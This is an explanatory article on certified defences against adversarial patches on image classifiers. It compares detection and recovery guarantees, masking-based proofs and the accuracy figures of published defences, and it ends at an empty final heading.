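# Certified detection versus certified recovery against adversarial patches

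## Adversarial patches and the two guarantees

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image that an attacker alters, leaving the rest unchanged, to make an image classifier return the wrong label. An image classifier is a program that gives each image one label from a fixed list. Because the change is confined to one region, an attacker can print the patch as a sticker and put it in front of a camera, without tampering with the computer that receives the image. Many defences against patches are empirical, meaning that they withstood the attacks tried on them. Certified defences come with a proof, valid for particular images, that covers every patch up to a stated size. Certified detection guarantees that the system will either return the correct label or raise an alert, while certified recovery guarantees that it will return the correct label, without the option of an alert.

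### The attack and the threat model

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) gave the standard physical demonstration in *Adversarial Patch*. They photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and the image classifier VGG16 labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added a printed sticker to the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in view. They had optimised the sticker over many images, positions, rotations and scales, so anyone with a colour printer could reuse it in other scenes. A person would notice such a sticker, but many classifiers run with nobody checking each input.

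It is less clear how well this carries over to commercial products. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks against commercial traffic-sign systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against certain functions, but overall success rates were much lower than the academic results had suggested. The threat is real but uneven, and a defender can't assume that their own system will resist it.

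A proof needs an exact statement of what the attacker may do. In the usual threat model the attacker gets one square patch of bounded size, puts it anywhere in the image (on top of the object, if that helps) and fills it with any pixels at all. The attacker also knows the whole defence, including the model's weights. A common size bound is about 2% of the image's pixels. On an image 224 pixels wide and high, the usual input size in this literature, that is a square 32 pixels on a side. Formally, the patched versions of a clean image x form the set

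A(x) = { (1 − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ z }

where P is a grid with ones inside an allowed square and zeros elsewhere, z is any image, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Outside the square the picture is x, and inside it the picture is whatever the attacker likes. The clean image belongs to A(x) too, since the attacker may leave the pixels alone.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* that a proof for square patches also covers any shape that fits inside the square, because an attacker who controls the square can choose to alter only part of it. The proof doesn't cover a long thin strip of the same area, because the strip doesn't fit. The assumption about patch size is more worrying than the one on shape. In their survey *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) note that a patch on a road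 sign grows in the camera's view as the car approaches, and that a capable attacker might place several patches.

### Why researchers wanted proofs

Early defences cleaned up the image before classifying it. Digital Watermarking masked dense regions of pixels that had an unusually strong influence on the classifier's error. Local Gradient Smoothing dimmed areas where pixel values change sharply, as they tend to do inside a patch. Both worked fairly well against attackers who did not account for them. Chiang and colleagues reran the attacks with the cleaning step included in the attacker's optimisation. With a 42 × 42 pixel patch, accuracy fell from 78% to 14% with Local Gradient Smoothing and from 56% to 13% with Digital Watermarking. These attackers could place patches only in the corners of the image, so they were weaker than the threat model above allows.

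*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a benchmark for models that locate and name objects, found that attacks adapted to existing defences can still substantially bypass them, although some designs held up relatively well.

Chiang and colleagues responded with the first certified defence against patches. Their method lets every pixel inside the patch take any possible value, and computes upper and lower bounds on the output of each layer of the network. If the true label's lowest possible score is higher than every other label's highest possible score, no patch at that position can change the answer. The image is certified if this holds for every position. In a later comparison on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes, the method certified 30.8% of images against a patch covering 2.4% of the pixels, and the model classified only 47.8% correctly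 without an attack.

### Correct label, or correct label or alert

Go back to the clean photograph of the banana. Call it x, and call its true label y. A defended system D takes in a picture and returns either a label or, if the design includes one, an alert, meaning a signal not to trust the label. The two guarantees are then:

- **Certified detection at x:** for every x′ in A(x), D(x′) = y or D(x′) = alert.
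- **Certified recovery at x:** for every x′ in A(x), D(x′) = y.

Suppose somebody puts the toaster sticker on the table, and it fits inside the allowed square. If the photograph has a detection certificate, the system will either return "banana" or raise an alert, even if the attacker moves or redesigns the sticker. If the photograph has a recovery certificate, the system can only return "banana".

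For any given image, recovery is the stronger guarantee, since a system that always returns the correct label y also meets the detection condition. Xiang and Mittal (2021) deliberately chose detection in *PatchGuard++* because the certified accuracy of defended models was far below the clean accuracy of undefended ones, and the weaker guarantee narrowed that gap.

Certified detection requires someone to choose a fallback, which is what happens after an alert. Xiang and Mittal suggest that a car return control to its driver. Huang, Ma and Li (2021) add the option of a conservative manoeuvre in *PatchCensor*, and a system with less at stake could discard the image. An attacker can also trigger alerts on purpose to deny the system an answer, so a detection certificate protects against undetected wrong labels but does not guarantee that the system stays available.

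Papers disagree about which label the detection condition should compare with the patched image's label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the true label, as above, and describes this as detecting all the harm. Other work, including the same group's earlier *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024), uses the label that the clean image received, which amounts to detecting all the changes. The two conditions are identical for images that the classifier gets right but differ for misclassified ones. In the 2025 paper's example, the classifier labels a cliff warning sign "no limit" and raises an alert. A patch might leave the wrong label in place and silence the alert. A guarantee about changes does not cover this case, because the label has not changed. A user surely wants the true-label version, because a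 driver approaching the cliff is in danger whether or not the patch caused the error.

### What the percentages count

Each guarantee applies to one clean image, and checking it requires the true label. Researchers therefore run the certification on a labelled test set before deployment and report the share of images that pass, called the certified accuracy. This figure means little without the name of the guarantee, because 70% certified detection and 70% certified recovery are different results.

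For instance, *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports 62.1% certified recovery on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, against a patch covering 2% of the pixels. This means that for 62.1% of the test images, no allowed patch can make the system return a wrong label. The other 37.9% have no such proof, though a successful attack on them may not exist. The figure is a lower bound on the system's accuracy on that test set under any allowed patch, so it doesn't need to be confirmed by running attacks.

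The floor does not apply to any particular picture taken later. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal state that they do not aim to guarantee individual images in the wild. A picture in use has no label and may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes existing recovery defences as designed mainly to give guarantees for clean images before deployment.

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the system classifies correctly. For a recovery defence, certified accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the patched versions of an image include the clean image itself. For a detector, clean accuracy depends on whether an alert on a correctly labelled clean image counts as an error. A detector that labels 840 of 1,000 clean images correctly but raises an alert on 90 of those 840 has a clean accuracy of 84% if alerts don't count as errors and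 75% if they do.

A detector that raised an alert on every image would satisfy the detection condition every time, for a certified detection rate of 100%, but it would be useless. The problem shows up only on clean images, so a detector's results should include either the clean alert rate, which is the share of unattacked images that set off an alert, or a clean accuracy that treats those alerts as errors.

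Huang and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 81.8% on ImageNet, the same as the undefended model's, and explain in a footnote that their definition ignores alerts. They define certified accuracy as the share of images that are both correctly labelled and free of an alert, which is 67.1% for a 2% patch. If alerts count as errors, their clean accuracy is therefore also 67.1%. The 14.7-point difference comes from ordinary images that are correctly labelled but still trigger an alert, about one image in seven. In their survey, Xiang and colleagues name three papers whose clean accuracy they call flawed because it does not count such alerts as errors. The 81.8% figure measures how good the underlying classifier is, but someone buying a detector needs the figure that counts alerts as errors.

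### Covering every patch with a few masks

Most of the stronger certified defences of both kinds use masking. The defence blanks out a square of the image and runs the base classifier, the ordinary model it protects, on the rest. If the mask covers the whole patch, the masked attacked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the base classifier gives the same output as it would without the attack, whatever the patch contains. A mask that covers only part of the patch does not guarantee this.

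The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so it uses a covering mask set, in which at least one mask entirely covers any allowed patch. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) applies such masks one at a time to detect attacks, and PatchCleanser adds a second round of masks to recover the label.

A 32-pixel square can sit in 193 × 193 = 37,249 places on a 224-pixel image, and running a classifier 37,249 times per picture is out of the question for most uses. Larger masks can share the work. Xiang and colleagues' PatchCleanser paper gives a rule for sizing them. Let n be the width of the image, p the largest patch width to defend against, and k the number of mask positions along each axis. The stride s, which is the distance from the start of one mask to the start of the next, and the mask width m are

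s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. To see why this leaves no gaps, number the pixels from 0 and slide a patch rightwards from the left edge. It first sticks out of the first mask when it starts at pixel m − p + 1. By the formula for m, that is pixel s, where the second mask begins.

With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the stride is 193/6 rounded up, or 33, and the masks are 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. On each axis, they start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last one shifted back to end at the image's edge. This gives 36 masks, each of which has four times the area of the patch and hides about 8% of the image.

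The bound is sharp. A patch 32 pixels wide that starts at pixel 32 ends at pixel 63, just inside the first mask. A patch one pixel wider, starting at the same pixel, extends past the right edge of the first mask and the left edge of the second, so no mask covers it and the proof no longer applies.

A smaller k takes less computation, but each mask hides more of the image. Three positions per axis would need only 9 masks, but each would be 96 pixels wide, nine times the area of the patch, and a classifier is more likely to fail with that much of the banana missing. Overestimating p is safer than underestimating it, because the guarantee doesn't cover patches larger than the estimate. In Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal's tests of recovery, overestimating the patch size barely affected clean accuracy, while certified accuracy declined gradually.

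Masks can also defend against other attackers, but with lower certified recovery. The same authors showed that masks built for six rectangles cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the pixels, from thin strips to squares. On 500 ImageNet images, certified recovery was 68.2% against a 1% square, 49.8% against any rectangle of at most that area, and 45.8% against two 1% squares at once. These gaps are large enough that two certified accuracies are hardly comparable unless they are for the same attacker.

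## Certifying that an attack will be flagged

A defender who has a covering mask set needs little else for detection. The detector runs the base classifier on the unmasked picture and on one copy for each mask. If every masked copy gets the same label as the unmasked picture, the detector returns that label. Otherwise, it raises an alert. With the 36 masks above, this takes 37 runs of the base classifier per picture.

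Write f for the base classifier and x_M for the picture x with mask M applied. For an arriving picture x̂, the rule is:

- **Alert** if f(x̂_M) ≠ f(x̂) for at least one mask M.
- Otherwise **return** f(x̂).

The rule doesn't use the true label, so it works on unlabelled pictures. Zhou and colleagues still describe masking-based detection this way in their 2026 paper.

Certification is a separate check that the defender runs on clean test images with known labels. An image x with true label y gets a detection certificate if f(x_M) = y for every mask M in the set, meaning the classifier labels the image correctly whichever one of the masks is applied.

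### The proof

Suppose that a clean image x passes this check, and an attacker adds a patch of any allowed size, position and content to produce x′. At least one mask in the set covers the whole patch. Call it M*. Under M*, the attacked picture and the clean picture are identical, so f(x′_M*) = f(x_M*) = y. That leaves two cases:

- If f(x′) = y, the attack has failed to change the label. The detector returns the correct label or raises an alert.
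- If f(x′) ≠ y, the unmasked prediction disagrees with the prediction under M*, so the detector raises an alert.

Both cases satisfy the definition of certified detection, which completes the proof. The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works, and it holds even if the attacker controls the unmasked prediction and the other 35 one-mask predictions. The rule requires unanimity because a wrong label could win a majority vote 35 to 1, but the one unaffected prediction is enough to block it when all predictions must agree.

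The certificate doesn't require the classifier to label the unmasked clean image correctly. If the classifier gets every masked copy right but the unmasked image wrong, the image is still certified, and the detector raises an alert on it. This almost never happens. Zhou and colleagues found only one such image among 8,751 ImageNet images that their classifier got wrong.

### A toy image with three masks

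Suppose that three masks, A, B and C, are enough to cover every allowed patch on a photograph of a dog. The classifier labels the clean photograph "dog" under each mask, so the photograph has a detection certificate. An attacker then adds a patch that changes the label to "cat". Mask A covers the patch, but B and C do not.

| Copy of the attacked photograph | Is the patch fully hidden? | Prediction |
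|---|---|---|
| No mask | No | cat |
| Mask A | Yes | dog |
| Mask B | No | cat |
| Mask C | No | cat |

The detector raises an alert because the prediction under mask A differs from the unmasked one. Mask A hides the patch, so the prediction under A stays "dog" however the attacker redesigns the patch. All four predictions can therefore agree only if they are all "dog", which is the correct answer. The detector can raise this alert without identifying which mask hides the patch or which label is correct. The alert is justified even though two of the three masked predictions are wrong here.

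Now suppose the only change is that mask B hides the dog's head, and the classifier returns "cat" under B even on the clean photograph. The photograph is no longer certified, because an attacker could put the patch under B, where the prediction is already wrong, and look for pixels that make the classifier return "cat" on the other three copies too. If they succeed, all four predictions agree and the detector returns "cat" without an alert.

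Such an attack need not exist for every uncertified image, but on ImageNet it usually does. Zhou and colleagues attacked uncertified images with a 32-pixel patch and evaded the detector on almost all of those from ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small pictures in 100 classes. On the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, they succeeded on more than a quarter. For ordinary photographs, the uncertified share is therefore a fair estimate of how many images are vulnerable.

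### Why masked predictions go wrong

Certified accuracy therefore depends on how well the classifier labels images with a square masked out. Traffic signs are a hard case because the information is in a small symbol at the centre. Speed limit signs for 30, 50 and 80, for example, look the same when the digits are hidden. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, measured the error of a small, normally trained network under each of 36 masks. Masks at the border gave an error of about 3%, but the four masks over the centre raised it to between 50% and 59%.

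Zhou and colleagues manually inspected ImageNet images that stayed uncertified even under their most permissive settings. Some contained objects from two classes, so when the mask hid one object, the classifier named the other. The rest showed a single object that appeared to be something else when the mask hid part of it. A better classifier would help with some of these images, but if a mask removes the only thing the label refers to, there may be no right answer.

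Training on masked pictures helps a great deal. *Minority Reports Defense* hid a random square in every training picture and gave the network an extra input marking the hidden pixels. Without this training, the defence was extremely ineffective. Accuracy on whole CIFAR-10 pictures was 92.5% with or without it.

### Three ways to build the detector

The best-known detectors differ mainly in what they mask and in which predictions they count.

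**Minority Reports** masks pixels and counts clusters of predictions instead of single ones. Its mask is two pixels wider than the largest patch and moves one pixel at a time, so nine neighbouring mask positions, in a 3 × 3 block, fully hide any given patch. In the simplest version, each 3 × 3 block votes for a label if all nine predictions match, and otherwise abstains. Votes for two different labels trigger an alert. Because a vote needs nine matching predictions, one wrong prediction on a clean picture can no longer trigger an alert by itself.

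The full version is even more tolerant. For each label, it drops the lowest of the nine confidence scores (the probabilities that the classifier assigns to that label) and averages the other eight. The block votes for a label if this average reaches a threshold, such as 0.9. The same proof works, except that every block on the clean image must now vote for the true label. If even one block abstains, the image can't be certified, because an attacker could put the patch exactly there and no fixed vote for the true label would remain.

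The drawback is the amount of computation. For a 5 × 5 patch on a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image, the network must run in full for each of the mask's 26 × 26 = 676 positions. Moving the mask in larger steps, as in the sizing rule above, would reduce the number of runs.

**PatchGuard++** cuts the cost by masking features, the intermediate values that a network computes at each location in the picture. Xiang and Mittal used BagNet-33, a network in which each feature depends on a window of only 33 × 33 pixels. A patch can therefore corrupt only a limited block of features. If p is the patch width, r the window width and s the distance in pixels between neighbouring windows, a mask of

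⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features per side is wide enough to cover that block. With a 32-pixel patch, a 33-pixel window and, say, s = 8, the mask is 8 features wide. The detector computes the features once and repeats only the cheap final step for each mask position. Xiang and Mittal put the computing cost of Minority Reports on CIFAR-10 at 100 times that of their own method.

PatchGuard++ also ignores masked predictions whose confidence is below a threshold, so only a confident disagreement with the unmasked label raises an alert. Its weak point is the network, which is less accurate because it can't combine distant parts of a picture at the feature stage. With BagNet-33, clean accuracy on ImageNet was at most 62.9% at the thresholds in Xiang and Mittal's results table.

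**PatchCensor** uses a vision transformer, a network that cuts the picture into square tiles, called tokens, which exchange information through attention. To hide a region, Huang and colleagues block the other tokens from attending to the tokens in it. In their example, a picture 30 pixels wide has 3 × 3 tokens, each 10 pixels wide. A patch 5 pixels wide can touch four tokens if it sits on a corner where they meet, so each mask removes a 2 × 2 block, and four mask positions cover every place the patch could be.

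A patch of width p can touch at most ⌈p / t⌉ + 1 tokens along each axis, where t is the token width. For a 32-pixel patch and 16-pixel tokens, that is three tokens. A 224-pixel picture has 14 tokens along each axis, so a 3 × 3 mask has 12 × 12 = 144 positions. This is four times as many as the 36 masks used on pixels above, but each mask is 48 pixels wide instead of 64. Because masks grow by whole tokens, a 17-pixel patch lowers certified accuracy as much as a 32-pixel one.

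PatchCensor is convenient because it works on a ready-made transformer without retraining. Huang and colleagues compared it with a version of Minority Reports adapted to use the same number of masks and a conventional network of similar accuracy. Without training on masked images, PatchCensor certified about 67% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, and the adapted Minority Reports certified 56%. Fine-tuning on masked images raised PatchCensor's figure only to 69.4%. When three sizes of transformer were tested on 1,000 ImageNet images, the smallest had the highest certified accuracy and the shortest running time.

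PatchCensor does not require retraining, but fine-tuning is advisable for traffic signs, which are again the exception. Fine-tuning raised certified accuracy on them from 40.9% to 70.3%.

*ScaleCert*, by Han, Xu and colleagues, is a detector in the same family that keeps only the most strongly activated neurons in an early layer, which reduces the number of places to mask. Zhou and colleagues class its guarantee as weaker than a deterministic proof.

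### What the confidence threshold trades away

The confidence threshold τ in PatchGuard++ affects both the alert rule and the certificate. When the detector ignores masked predictions with confidence below τ, those predictions can't expose an attack even if they are correct. The certificate therefore requires every one-mask prediction on the clean image to be correct with confidence above τ.

Raising τ makes the detector ignore more stray disagreements on clean images, so it raises fewer false alerts and clean accuracy goes up. But fewer images meet the stricter condition, so certified accuracy goes down. Xiang and Mittal measured both accuracies on ImageNet and ImageNette, an easier subset with ten classes. They used a patch covering 2% of the pixels and counted an alert on a clean image as an error.

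| Threshold τ | ImageNette, clean | ImageNette, certified detection | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, certified detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96.9% | 87.7% | 62.9% | 28.0% |
| 0.7 | 96.6% | 90.2% | 62.7% | 32.0% |
| 0.6 | 96.1% | 91.8% | 62.1% | 35.5% |
| 0.5 | 95.3% | 92.9% | 60.9% | 39.0% |

On ImageNette, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 reduces clean accuracy by 1.6 points and raises certified accuracy by 5.2. On ImageNet, the same change reduces clean accuracy by 2 points and raises certified accuracy by 11. The tradeoff is worse when the threshold drops further to 0.3, which reduces clean accuracy on ImageNet by another 4.8 points and raises certified accuracy by only 6.4.

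*Minority Reports Defense* shows the same pattern on CIFAR-10. At its highest alert threshold, clean accuracy is 92.4% and certified accuracy is 43.8%. Lowering the threshold can raise certified accuracy to 62.1% with a loss of 1.8 points of clean accuracy, but raising it to 77.6% reduces clean accuracy to 78.8%. A very high threshold therefore seems worthwhile only if attacks are rare and alerts are expensive.

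A detector's clean and certified accuracy should be reported at the same threshold. Huang and colleagues list Minority Reports with 92.5% clean and 77.6% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they ignore alerts when computing clean accuracy. The detector's clean accuracy is 78.8% at the threshold that gives 77.6% certified accuracy, almost 14 points lower than the listed figure.

PatchGuard++'s low certified accuracy on ImageNet comes partly from its network and partly from its threshold, τ. Zhou and colleagues separated the two effects by applying its alert rule to a modern transformer that labels 82.5% of clean images correctly. At τ = 0.5, the change of network raised certified accuracy from 39.0% to 61.4%. On the same transformer, certified accuracy fell to 42.4% at τ = 0.8 and 13.7% at τ = 0.9, while the plain rule, which has no threshold, reached 69.3%.

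Zhou and colleagues' own detector, HiCert, uses the threshold in the opposite way. It raises an alert if any masked prediction disagrees with the unmasked label, or agrees with it but has confidence below τ. A clean image can then be certified even if some of its one-mask predictions are wrong, provided that all the wrong ones have confidence below τ.

The proof again uses the mask that covers the patch. With that mask applied, the attacker can change neither the predicted label nor its confidence. If the label is correct, the earlier argument applies. If it is wrong, its confidence is low. An attacker who makes the model predict the same wrong label on the unmasked picture then triggers the low-confidence alert, and one who makes it predict any other wrong label triggers the disagreement alert.

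At τ = 0.8, HiCert's certified accuracy on ImageNet is 82.0%, which is 12.7 points above the plain rule's and half a point below the transformer's clean accuracy of 82.5%. But unlike the plain rule, HiCert can raise an alert on a clean image that it has certified, and it does raise one on nearly half of the clean images that the transformer labels correctly. The share of images that are correctly labelled, certified and free of an alert falls from 69.3% under the plain rule to 42.4% under HiCert.

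## Certifying that the correct label is returned

Disagreement among masked predictions does not by itself show which label is true. In the attacked dog photograph, the classifier predicted "dog" under mask A and "cat" under masks B and C. A photograph of a cat with a patch that only mask B hides could produce the same three predictions. The prediction under B would stay "cat", and the other two would match if the attacker found pixels that produce "dog" under A and "cat" under C.

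Both clean photographs can have detection certificates, since the classifier may label each of them correctly under every mask. But a rule that uses only the three predicted labels must return the same label for both attacked pictures, so it will mislabel the dog if it returns the majority label and the cat if it returns the minority label. Recovery needs more evidence than one round of masking provides, so PatchCleanser masks the picture a second time.

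### Double masking, step by step

The method of Xiang and colleagues uses one covering mask set for both rounds and ignores the unmasked prediction. It works as follows:

1. **First round.** Run the base classifier on one copy of the picture for each mask.
2. **Unanimous case.** If all the one-mask predictions agree, return that label and stop.
3. **Find the dissenters.** Otherwise, call the most common label the majority. Every mask that gave a different label is a dissenter.
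4. **Second round.** Take a dissenting mask, leave it in place, and add each mask in the set in turn. If all the resulting two-mask predictions agree, return the dissenter's label and stop. If they don't, discard this dissenter and try the next.
5. **Default.** If no dissenter passes, return the majority label.

One of the masks added in step 4 is the dissenting mask. Adding it again does not change the masked image, so the predictions compared always include the one made with the dissenting mask alone. If all the predictions agree, they must agree on that prediction's label.

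The second round works because it helps distinguish first-round masks that hide the patch from those that don't. If the first mask hides the whole patch, the rest of the image is clean, and a good classifier usually gives the same answer when a second mask is added. If the first mask misses the patch, the patch can still affect the answer, but one of the second masks will hide it and the answer is likely to change.

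### The dog photograph again

In the first round on the attacked dog photograph, "cat" wins by two to one and mask A is the only dissenter. The second round keeps A in place:

| Masks on the attacked photograph | Is the patch fully hidden? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | Yes | dog |
| A and B | Yes | dog |
| A and C | Yes | dog |

All three agree, so the defence returns "dog", even though it lost the first vote.

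A subtler attacker might change only the prediction under B, so that the first round gives dog, cat, dog. B's prediction is now in the minority. B alone gives "cat", but adding A hides the patch and gives "dog". Because the two-mask predictions disagree, the defence discards B's prediction and returns the majority label, "dog".

Now suppose one prediction is different. Mask A hides the dog's head and mask C hides its legs. On the clean photograph, the classifier predicts "dog" with either mask alone but "cat" with both. The attacker repeats the original attack, and the second round for mask A now gives dog, dog, cat. The defence discards A, the only mask that was hiding the patch, and returns "cat".

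Because of that one wrong prediction, the photograph is not certified for recovery. It is still certified for detection, because every one-mask prediction on the clean photograph is "dog".

### The proof

Write x_M,N for the picture x with masks M and N both applied. The base classifier f has **two-mask correctness** on a clean image x with true label y if

f(x_M,N) = y for every M and every N in the mask set.

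Two-mask correctness includes the case M = N, so all the one-mask predictions must be correct too. The theorem is that if the mask set is covering and f has two-mask correctness on x, double masking returns y for every x′ in A(x).

Let M* be a mask that hides the whole patch in x′. Under M*, the attacked and clean pictures are identical, and they stay identical when a second mask goes on top. Therefore f(x′_M*) = y, and f(x′_M*,N) = y for every mask N. The algorithm can return a label in three ways:

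- **All one-mask predictions agree.** The prediction under M* is one of them, and it is y. The returned label is therefore y.
- **A dissenter passes the second round.** Call its mask N. One of its two-mask predictions comes from applying M* on top of N. This hides the patch, so the prediction is y. Since all of N's two-mask predictions agree, the returned label is y.
- **No dissenter passes, and the algorithm returns the majority.** Suppose the majority label were wrong. Then M*, which gives y, would be a dissenter. All its two-mask predictions are y, so it would have passed. This contradicts the assumption that no dissenter passed, so the majority label must be y.

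The argument does not depend on how many votes the majority has. The default could be any label from the first round, as long as the procedure checks every mask whose prediction disagrees with it. The majority label is used because it is a sensible default for clean pictures that have no certificate.

On unpatched images, PatchCleanser can return the wrong label because of a single mask. If one mask hides a dog's head and the classifier then predicts "cat" whatever else is hidden, PatchCleanser returns "cat" even though the predictions under the other 35 masks are correct. This seems to be rare, since PatchCleanser's clean accuracy on ImageNet is 83.9% with a vision transformer that scores 84.8% undefended.

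### The cost of a second round

With 36 masks, two-mask correctness covers 36 × 36 = 1,296 ordered pairs. Applying two masks in either order gives the same image, so only 666 pairs are distinct, made up of 630 pairs of different masks and 36 that use the same mask twice. The image is certified only if the classifier labels all 666 masked versions correctly.

Certification happens before deployment, so its computation time is tolerable. After deployment, a picture needs only 36 runs of the classifier if the first-round predictions are unanimous. Each dissenting prediction adds up to 35 more runs, which an attacker can exploit to slow the system down. Xiang and colleagues measured an average of 672 milliseconds per clean ImageNet picture on one graphics card, compared with 17 for the undefended transformer. Using only 4 masks reduces the time to 79 milliseconds, but the masks are much larger.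 Certified recovery against a 2% patch drops from 62.2% to 44.3%, while clean accuracy drops by only about one percentage point.

An appendix to the same paper describes challenger masking, a second round that takes less computation. It picks two masks whose predictions differ, a candidate and a challenger, and runs the classifier once with both applied. The challenger replaces the candidate if the result matches the challenger's label and is eliminated otherwise. This continues until only one label is left.

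Under two-mask correctness, a mask that hides the patch can't lose a contest, because the prediction with both masks applied is always y. The certificate is therefore the same as for double masking. Each contest removes one mask, so 36 masks need at most 36 + 35 = 71 model runs. Clean accuracy is somewhat lower, because an incorrect dissenting prediction can now be returned without unanimous agreement, but this looks like a good trade-off for a system with a hard time limit.

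### Which pictures earn a certificate

A classifier's ordinary accuracy poorly predicts its certified accuracy. Without a defence, the vision transformer scores 84.8% on ImageNet and ResNet, a standard convolutional network, scores 82.3%. With PatchCleanser defending against a 2% patch, their certified accuracies are 62.1% and 53.0%. Xiang and colleagues attribute this gap to the transformer's greater tolerance of hidden pixels.

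Training can supply some of that tolerance. PatchCleanser's default recipe hides two random 128-pixel squares in each training picture. For ResNet on CIFAR-10, this raised certified recovery against a 2.4% patch from 39.4% to 78.8%. On photographs of house numbers, certified recovery rose from 0.9% to 65.3%. Clean accuracy alone would not have revealed this improvement, since it only moved from 96.6% to 96.9%. The transformer gained much less on ImageNet, from 59.4% to 62.1%.

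Random squares often miss the places where a mask does the most damage. Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) therefore trained the classifier on the masks that raise its error the most, leaving the defence algorithm and its proof unchanged. Trying every pair of masks on every training picture would be too slow, so they used a greedy search to find approximately the worst ones. For a transformer on ImageNet with a 3% patch, certified recovery rose from 58.1% to 62.3%, with a small loss of clean accuracy.

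Average certified accuracy hides large differences between classes. PatchCleanser certified every test picture of hamsters and African hunting dogs, but only 4% of pictures of screens and of Appenzellers, a breed of dog. Pictures with larger objects were generally certified more often, which makes sense because a 32-pixel patch can cover a small object completely. For someone who needs to recognise three or four particular things, the certified accuracy on those classes is more useful than the average.

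Xiang and colleagues also compared the certificate with an actual attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The defended transformer classified 77.2% correctly when the attacker tried one patch position and 69.9% when the attacker tried ten positions with more computation. Its certified accuracy was 63.6%. The attacker had optimised the patches against the undefended model, so an attack aimed at PatchCleanser might lower accuracy further, but it can't push it below 63.6%.

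### The older route: voting over strips

Before double masking, a common approach was to classify many small pieces of the picture separately, count each predicted label as one vote, and return the label with the most votes. Levine and Feizi introduced this in 2020 as de-randomized smoothing. In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues study a version in which each piece is a vertical strip and the defence blanks out everything else. A strip can start at any column and wrap around the edge, so a picture 224 pixels wide has 224 strips and gets 224 votes.

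A patch can affect only the strips that it touches. If the patch is m pixels wide and the strips are b pixels wide, it touches at most

Δ = m + b − 1

of them. In the worst case, all Δ of these strips would have voted for the leading label and the attacker switches them all to the runner-up. The leader loses Δ votes and the runner-up gains Δ, so the lead shrinks by 2Δ. A clean picture gets a recovery certificate if the true label leads every other label by more than 2Δ votes.

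With strips 19 pixels wide and a 32-pixel patch, Δ is 32 + 19 − 1 = 50, so the lead must exceed 2Δ = 100. If the clean photograph has 160 votes for "dog" and 50 for "cat", the lead is 110. After the worst possible attack the count is 110 to 100, and "dog" still wins. If the clean count is 155 to 60, the lead is only 95, and an attacker could change the count to 105 to 110, making "cat" the winner.

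Unlike two-mask correctness, this rule tolerates wrong predictions, and in the first example 64 of the 224 votes were not for "dog". But each vote is based on much less of the image. A 19-pixel strip shows about 8% of it, whereas two of PatchCleanser's 64-pixel masks leave at least 83% visible. Many strips contain nothing recognisable, so large leads are hard to get.

Levine and Feizi's method with a convolutional network labelled 44.4% of clean ImageNet images correctly and certified 14.0% against a patch covering 2% of the image. Salman and colleagues replaced the network with a vision transformer and reached 69.3% clean accuracy and 38.3% certified recovery. Using strips 37 pixels wide raised clean accuracy to 73.2% and left certified recovery almost unchanged, at 38.2%.

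The transformer also made voting faster, because it can drop the tokens that lie entirely in the blank area. With 19-pixel strips, it took 31.5 seconds to process a batch of 1,024 pictures, compared with 694.5 seconds for a convolutional network of similar size. Moving the strip 10 pixels at a time instead of one reduced the transformer's time to 3.2 seconds, but also lowered certified recovery to 36.9%.

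### Double masking at higher speed

Strips can still reduce the computation needed for double masking. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) splits a transformer into two parts. In the first part, each token exchanges information only with tokens in its own strip, so a patch can corrupt only a limited block of features. The defence runs this part once, then applies double masking to the features and repeats only the second part, in which all tokens can interact.

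The designer chooses where to split. A late split leaves little to repeat, so the defence runs almost as fast as an undefended model. An early split requires more repetition but gives the network more layers to combine distant parts of the picture. The table compares versions of PatchCURE with other defences on ImageNet, all tested against a 2% patch on the same graphics card. The transformer has 12 attention layers.

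| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified recovery | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended transformer | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust setting | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCleanser, fastest setting | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCURE, 32-pixel strips, split after layer 6 | 81.8% | 47.4% | 34.4 |
| PatchCURE, 32-pixel strips, split after layer 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
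| PatchCURE, 16-pixel strips, split after layer 12 | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| Strip voting with a transformer, most robust setting | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |

PatchCURE with 16-pixel strips is more than 80 times as fast as PatchCleanser's most robust setting but certifies 14 percentage points fewer pictures. It also beats strip voting in every column. Slowing PatchCURE from 182 to 34 pictures per second raises clean accuracy by 5.5 points but barely improves certified recovery. If 12 pictures per second is fast enough, PatchCleanser would be the better choice.

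The fast versions also perform worse against large patches. The version with 32-pixel strips and the last possible split was the most sensitive of those tested, because each of its features depends on a large region that a patch can touch.

### Can one round be enough?

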